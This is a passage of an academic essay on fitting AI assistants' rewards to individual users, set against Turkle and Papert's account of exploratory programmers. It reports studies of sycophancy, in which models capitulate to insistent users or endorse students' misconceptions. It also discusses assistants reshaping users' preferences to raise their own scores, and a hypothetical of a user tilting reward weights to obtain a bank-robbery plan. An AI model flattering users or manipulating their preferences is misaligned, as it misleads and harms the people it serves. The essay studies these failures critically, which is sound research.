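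Suppose developers made harmlessness one component of a reward whose weights depend on the user's choices. If a plan for robbing a bank scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a refusal scored 0.1 and 1, any user whose choices gave helpfulness more than about 56 per cent of the weight would get the plan. A would-be robber could make those choices on purpose. It is safer to maximise r(x, y, u) only over replies that pass a test of harm that ignores the user's preferences. The test may still take account of facts about the user, since a dose of medicine that is safe for an adult can injure a child, but the standard is the same for both.

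Matching the share of raters can't replace such a test. Halpern and colleagues (2025) show how to remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, but harmful views aren't always unusual. Kazeev and Phan cite an estimate that roughly 30 per cent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. The explorers in the houses example make up the same share, so a developer can't decide whether to accommodate a minority from its size alone.

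Kazeev and Phan do not include harmlessness among their four requirements, however. They say only that limits on lawful but harmful replies remain in place. A matter belongs in their floor if something outside people's preferences can settle it, and this criterion works better for some harms than for others. Doctors can establish whether a dose is dangerous, but no measurement can establish whether a joke is too cruel. By this criterion, part of harmlessness belongs in the floor and part can vary.

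Pluralists can accept most of this, and Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that leading pluralist proposals already include limits. The two sides disagree about which requirements belong in the floor and who decides. One objection is that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are products of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that they are defending these requirements from within a tradition, but reply that each can be judged by something other than popularity. Accuracy, for example, can be checked against reality, and competence can be judged by results.

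The pluralist can answer that somebody still has to choose which results count. Kazeev and Phan base that choice on the user's goal, and let it vary when the goal is contested. But Lisa's teachers also believed they were upholding competence, and they could have pointed to an external benchmark, since large programs are easier to maintain when people divide them into sealed modules. Their teaching failed when measured by whether Lisa wanted to keep programming. A competence floor that included planning would turn her teachers' preference into a rule for everyone.

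## Where fitting a model to each user departs from epistemological pluralism

A reward fitted to each user seems to rule out the mistake of Lisa's teachers, because the assistant would learn that Lisa likes to write her own procedures and would help her write them. But a developer who fits r(x, y, u) to her choices learns only what she likes, whereas a teacher who accepts her approach has judged that it is a good way to program. The two would usually give her the same help, but they would differ when she likes something that is false or does her no good, or when her choices are a poor guide to how she would rather work.

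### Validity and liking

Turkle and Papert defended Anne's painted-over birds as good programming, and they could point to a program that worked. People can argue about whether an approach is valid, and they can be wrong. A reward fitted to one person's choices can't show that her approach is invalid, because it gives a high score to whatever she keeps choosing.

Suppose the beginner changes the 4 to a 3, gets a triangle that points downwards, and writes that the computer has drawn it wrong. In one reply, the model agrees with her and supplies a corrected triangle. In another, it explains that the computer followed the code, and asks which way the first line was heading. If she picks the first reply, she may like ready-made code, or she may like to hear that she was right. One comparison doesn't show which, so a developer who wanted to respect the first preference could end up serving the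 second. Researchers call this failure sycophancy, meaning that the model tells users what they want to hear even when it is untrue or against their interests.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that an assistant that mirrors each user's opinions is pluralistic only on average, because its replies vary across users but each user sees only their own view. To test how readily assistants give way, they wrote 198 short conversations in which a user states an opinion and then insists on it without offering new evidence. In one, the user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency and complains that the assistant is too cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73 per cent of the conversations. When it changed its position, human coders found a good reason in 18 per cent of cases and capitulation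 in 49 per cent. GPT-4o did worse on a subset of 100 conversations.

These figures probably overstate the problem. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so an assistant that moved towards them may have been right to. The coders were also told to count doubtful cases as capitulation, which would raise the share of capitulations (although Vishwarupe and colleagues call it a lower bound). The complaint about mirroring applies better to opinions than to ways of working. An assistant that helps Lisa write her own procedures hasn't flattered her, even if it never mentions the library, because she already knows the library is there.

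Neither model in that test had a profile of the user, so sycophancy doesn't depend on personalisation, but personalisation can make it worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for invented users. It counted only inappropriate agreement, where an assistant endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. Putting a one-paragraph description of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while a description of somebody else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

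Studies using other methods also find that the effect is common but not inevitable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 American students. When they gave five models a stored profile of the student, three became significantly more flattering in their personal advice, by as much as 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) traces much of the problem in assistants with memory to the step that extracts memories from past chats. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that personalisation made nine models more emotionally validating. It also made them challenge the user's assumptions more when their role was to give advice, and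 less when they were acting as a social peer. This is mildly reassuring for programming tutors, whose role is closer to an adviser's.

All of these researchers gave information about a user to a finished model rather than training a reward on that user's choices, which could be riskier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined three large sets of human comparisons and found that people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often in cases where the user was right. In Anthropic's 2022 data, the preferred reply was more agreeable 35.5 per cent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 per cent of the time. In a newer dataset with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent. Under a single reward, the choices of other raters partly offset those of raters who love agreement. A reward conditioned on each user removes that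 offset. It helps the explorer, whose preferences differ from those of the planners in the majority, but it also lets a person who can't bear correction train the model to agree with her.

Pluralism can also go wrong in a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and "user-centricity", without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for user-centricity rewarded replies that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation", which a pluralist might also have written. The researchers then trained a small model to meet criteria for 20 such values and, separately, criteria for their opposites. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent after training on the values and 36.9 per cent after training on their opposites. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause it, but it was in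 the same direction for all 20.

A tutor that agrees with a student's mistake may leave the student with a lasting misunderstanding. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, argue that tutors need "corrective friction", meaning that they point out a student's mistake and help to correct it. They built conversations around 360 misconceptions in six subjects, including computer science. After the tutor's first answer, the student pushes back by misusing advanced jargon, citing class notes, or asking not to be told that they are wrong. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed or blurred the misconception in 14.1 per cent of 4,529 replies to this pressure. The true rate could be above 20 per cent, because people who checked 98 replies on which two AI judges had agreed found 10 failures that both judges had missed. Kasneci and Kasneci don't show that students learn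 less as a result.

Kasneci and Kasneci want tutors to correct false beliefs about the subject, such as a mistaken belief about how many times a loop runs, though they accept that tutors may soften a correction because harsh feedback can put learners off. Lisa's teachers could have called their own behaviour corrective friction, since they didn't back down when she objected, but her programs worked, so they weren't correcting a false belief. A pluralist tutor would therefore contradict the beginner about why her triangle points downwards and leave her free to fix it by trial and error.

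Developers can build that division into an assistant by letting the user's profile affect only the choice among replies that are already true and sound, much as Kazeev and Phan propose. The spread between models suggests that this is feasible. Somebody still has to judge which approaches are sound. Pluralists make that judgment openly, and no amount of data about what each user likes can replace it.

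### Liking and benefit

An honest assistant can still give people help that they like but don't benefit from. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell which of two replies will help them. They had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 questions, which were either arithmetic word problems or trivia that requires several searches. Participants saw both plans for a question and picked the one they expected to help them answer more quickly and accurately. They then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to follow it a step at a time, with a calculator or a search tool. The 126 participants made 5,584 comparisons and carried out plans 4,388 times.

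Nobody could try both plans on the same question, because they would know the answer the second time. Balepur and colleagues therefore had to separate the quality of a plan from the ability of the people who happened to get it. They used item response theory, a method from exam design. In simplified form, the chance that a person answers correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−g · (s − d)))

where s is the person's skill, d is the difficulty of the question when tackled with that plan, and g is how sharply the result depends on skill. This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, with a person competing against a question instead of one reply against another. They modelled the time taken for correct answers in a similar way, and counted the plan with the lower difficulty as the more helpful one.

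The table shows how often different signals identified the more helpful plan. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Signal | Arithmetic | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that most users preferred | 52.0 per cent | 55.7 per cent |
| Plan that GPT-4o judged more helpful to users | 58.7 per cent | 56.3 per cent |
| Plan that worked better for an AI agent | 57.3 per cent | 62.7 per cent |
| Plan that each of six reward models scored higher | 51.3 to 60.0 per cent | 50.7 to 53.3 per cent |

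Every signal was right less than 63 per cent of the time, and the users' preferences were barely better than chance on arithmetic. The reward models were generally better at predicting which plan people would like.

Balepur and colleagues assigned plans at random, so they could compare people who got the plan they had picked with people who got the plan they had rejected. Accuracy and speed rarely differed between the two groups. This counts against a possible defence of personalisation, that the majority's favourite fails because people need different plans and each person picks well for themselves. Balepur and colleagues conclude that learning each user's preferences wouldn't close the gap between what people prefer and what helps them.

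They also read all 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. One question asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. The popular plan used a single search, which led one user to an irrelevant page, while everyone who followed the plan with two smaller searches got the answer. In a problem about a basketball player's average, most people preferred the familiar method, adding up the whole season before dividing. Only 30 per cent of those who used it got the right answer on their first try, whereas everyone who worked out a single game did. A profile built from such choices would keep offering people the method they already knew.

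The experiment measured speed and accuracy, not learning, and a plan that slows someone down might teach them more. It also compared plans only with other plans, so it can't show whether an exploratory user would do better with something like Reply B. Participants were predicting the value of plans they hadn't tried. A beginner who had spent a month with each kind of help might choose more wisely.

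Developers of AI tutors may still be tempted to judge them by student satisfaction. In one evaluation from *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), a judge reads two tutoring conversations and decides which tutor better fits a student's stated preference, either for direct instruction or for working things out through questions. Satisfied replies from the student count for a tutor, and complaints count against it even if it adapts afterwards. This is a sensible way to measure fit, but it doesn't measure whether the student learned the topic. Developers who trained a tutor to win such comparisons would be assuming something like the matching hypothesis, which has found little support in classroom studies.

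Students don't always want direct help, however. *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026) found that 68 per cent of students preferred direct help with programming, while 62 per cent of educators preferred indirect help. But in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), a survey of 330 students, 66 per cent wanted hints that would let them continue thinking, and in open-ended answers 55 per cent said that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly. The same student could sincerely want hints at the start of term and direct help an hour before a deadline.

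The mathematics would also allow developers to fit r(x, y, u) to what the beginner can program without help a week later, instead of to what people like. This would be slow and expensive, but it would largely avoid mistaking what people like for what benefits them. Developers would still have to decide what counts as benefit. Lisa got good grades, so a reward based on grades would have scored her teachers' methods highly. But she lost the feeling that the work was hers, and how much she liked a way of working is some evidence of whether she had that feeling. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that an assistant that pursued helpfulness alone could become paternalistic.

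### Choices that hide a style

A user-conditioned reward is fitted to what people choose, say or do, which can mislead when they have learned to conform. One student told Turkle and Papert that programming on her Macintosh had been a private passion until she entered MIT. "I got my wrists slapped enough times and I changed my ways," she said. They observed that planning is sometimes a façade. After two months of her course, Lisa would have chosen the library procedure over her own, and an assistant would have recorded her as a planner.

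Collecting more data doesn't solve this. A system might give Reply A after two planner-like answers, assuming that each answer reveals a person's style correctly 70 per cent of the time. If explorers have learned to give the planner's answer nine times out of ten, about 81 per cent of them will give it both times and get the finished program. Asking more questions tends to make the system more confident in its mistake, because most of the explorers' answers will still be the planner's.

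The usual tests of a personalised reward model wouldn't expose the error either. They check whether the model predicts a person's later choices, and Lisa's later choices would also be a planner's. The model would therefore predict her behaviour accurately while still being wrong about how she would work if nobody objected.

An assistant can also be too sure that a user has a hidden style. Someone who took up planning under pressure may come to like it, and an assistant that kept steering her back to small steps would be as presumptuous as Lisa's teachers. Developers can reduce the problem without deciding what anyone's true style is. An assistant could occasionally offer every user an approach they don't usually choose, when nothing is at stake, and ask afterwards how it went. Lisa might respond differently at home than in a class where a teaching fellow would see her code.

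The problem comes from inferring a user's type and acting on it, so an assistant that offers every user both kinds of help avoids most of the problem.

### Preferences that change along the way

People also change their approach for ordinary reasons. Bricoleurs can look like planners when the work is familiar, and the behaviour types in the Estonian Python course didn't last from one midterm to the next. A user's profile may therefore be out of date within a couple of months.

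An assistant can also change what a user prefers. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that preferences have layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and that they change over time, partly through interaction with other people and with tools. For example, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain, as beginners' preferences must often be. A beginner who gets a finished program every day for a month may start to think of programming as asking for programs. If the assistant then asks what she prefers, she'll say finished programs, and her answer will seem to confirm her profile even though the assistant helped form that preference.

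Kanwal and Tran express this by making preferences part of what changes at each step:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences and b is her beliefs, all at time t. The assistant's action is a, and m is the way the product presents information and choices. The next values of x, θ and b depend on their current values and on what the assistant and its designers do. With an ordinary user-conditioned reward, u is something to discover. In this model, each reply helps determine later values of u, so an assistant could raise its score by making users easier to please.

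Kanwal and Tran propose several constraints on an assistant's influence. One, reflective endorsement, requires that at the end of the period the person wouldn't prefer to have had an available alternative. That works well for someone who complained about small steps and was later glad of them. But a successful manipulator would also pass, because it would have shaped the person who is looking back. Lisa's case might have passed too, if she had come to believe that the computer really was "just a tool".

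Another of their constraints, bounded influence, is meant to catch such cases. It compares a person's expected preferences under the assistant with those expected under some baseline, and limits both the gap at each step and the total over time. Much therefore depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran suggest might be a human tutor in education. If the tutor were one of Lisa's teaching fellows, an assistant could put as much pressure on her to plan as they did without exceeding the limits. Kanwal and Tran say that the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the limits are open questions, and they report no experiment.

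A complete ban on influence would be no better, since education is supposed to change what people want. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier finding that students' preferences about teaching can rest on mistaken folk theories, and that these preferences change when someone corrects the theory. Pluralism also allows a teacher to change Lisa's tastes, as long as planning is something she can take up for her own reasons.

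An assistant can remedy much of the risk from old profiles with simple steps, such as basing its guess on the current task, letting old evidence expire, and showing the user what it has stored. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for excessive personalisation in assistants with memory, also covers a related failure, in which the assistant confirms memories that the system never stored. Kanwal and Tran add the more general rule that the less certain an assistant is about what a person wants, the more it should do to keep her options open. For the beginner, this favours a reply that leaves both options open, perhaps one working house with an offer to build the street or take the house apart. Design can't settle whether her present or future self should have the final say.

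### A medium and an adapting helper

The computers that Turkle and Papert admired worked the same way for every user. Logo's turtle moved the same way when Alex typed FORWARD 100 as when his classmates did, and the children produced different things because they used it differently. An assistant fitted to each user does some of the work of shaping the medium, which the children did themselves with Logo.

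Papert had drawn a similar contrast in 1980, in his book *Mindstorms*. He wrote that many schools used the computer to program the child, whereas in his vision "the child programs the computer". Rismanchian and Doroudi, in *Learning by Co-constructing with Stupid (but Useful) Generative AI*, apply this to language models, arguing that they are better as building material than as tutors. When they asked ChatGPT for turtle code that draws a sheep, it produced a jumble of legs, ears and body in roughly the right places. One of the two researchers edited the code into a much better sheep. A child who couldn't have drawn a sheep from nothing might still see what was wrong with the jumble and move the parts.

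Part of this argument is out of date, because it relied on models that drew a nine-pointed star when asked for eight points, and newer models are far better at such tasks. But an assistant can also leave something unfinished on purpose for the learner to do, as Reply B does, and the learner can take apart a correct program just as she can a faulty one. Assistants can therefore serve as a medium in Papert's sense, as long as the user is free to change what they produce.

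Hidden adaptation is harder to reconcile with that role. Planners may object to a hidden profile more than exploratory users would. Exploratory users like transparency, but the bricoleurs whom Turkle and Papert observed wanted it in their own programs, and an assistant is somebody else's program.

Exploratory users would have a different complaint. They learn about something by playing with it, which works best if it stays the same while they play. Suppose the beginner repeats a request with the word "slowly" added, to see what the word changes. If the assistant has also updated its estimate of her in the meantime, she can't tell whether the word or the update made the difference.

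Some users may also not want a helper that remembers them. Robin told Turkle and Papert that she didn't like establishing relationships with machines, because "relationships are for people". Lisa was frightened to find herself looking for feeling in the computer. An assistant that recalled her poems and wrote to her warmly might have put her at ease, or been what she was trying to avoid.

Visible controls would help with most of this. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that when an assistant changes its position, the product should show the old position beside the new one and mark whether new evidence or the user's preference caused the change. Something similar would work for style. The product could show the beginner a note above the reply that the assistant is keeping its examples short because of her earlier choices, with a button to turn this off. This is easier with a named setting than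 with the unlabelled numbers of variational preference learning. Better still, the user could program the assistant's manner herself by writing the profile and changing it to see what happens.

### Private help and public respect

Turkle and Papert wanted respect for the soft approach as well as tools that suit it, and they warned that having many technical methods doesn't by itself lead to pluralism. For example, the IBM PC and the Macintosh each suited some people, but their users argued about which company had got it right. Turkle and Papert thought both sides were really defending their own ways of thinking.

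Assistants fitted to each user could end even that quarrel without changing anybody's mind. Lisa would get small, transparent pieces of code at home, her classmates would get modules, and none of them would know that the others worked differently. The course would still teach that planning is the right way, and its graders could still mark her down. The course might even become harder to reform, because students who get what they need in private have less reason to complain.

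The best reply is that Lisa needs help this term, and a change in the culture of computing could take decades. Private help might also lead to public change, because if more people like her stayed in computing, some of them would teach it. Turkle and Papert hoped that technology would shift attitudes. They welcomed object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of interacting objects instead of a list of instructions, because it gave professional standing to a way of thinking that suited soft programmers. But professionals used that method openly and built respected work with it, while a preference stored in one person's account has no such effect on her colleagues.

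Companies do have some influence over whether people respect different ways of programming, because so many people read what their assistants write. An assistant that calls a planned program "the proper version" and one built in small steps "beginner mode" repeats the condescension of the Macintosh's slogan, even if every user gets the mode she prefers. Developers can easily change those labels. They could also have the assistant tell a student who apologises for not planning that experienced programmers sometimes work as she does.

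Deciding who sets the standard of good work is harder. Vishwarupe and colleagues face this question in their own test, where coders could call a change of position principled only if they could quote a reason from the reply. They acknowledge that this rule suits people with research training better than people who rely on experience or oral tradition, and suggest reporting scores under several standards. A company could similarly have both bricoleurs and planners write its criteria for good code. That would give people like Lisa a say in how others judge their work, which even a well-fitted personal reward doesn't.

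Even then, a company controls only its own criteria. An assistant could have helped Robin in private, where her teaching fellow wouldn't have laughed at her, but he would still have thought taking programs apart was a waste of time.
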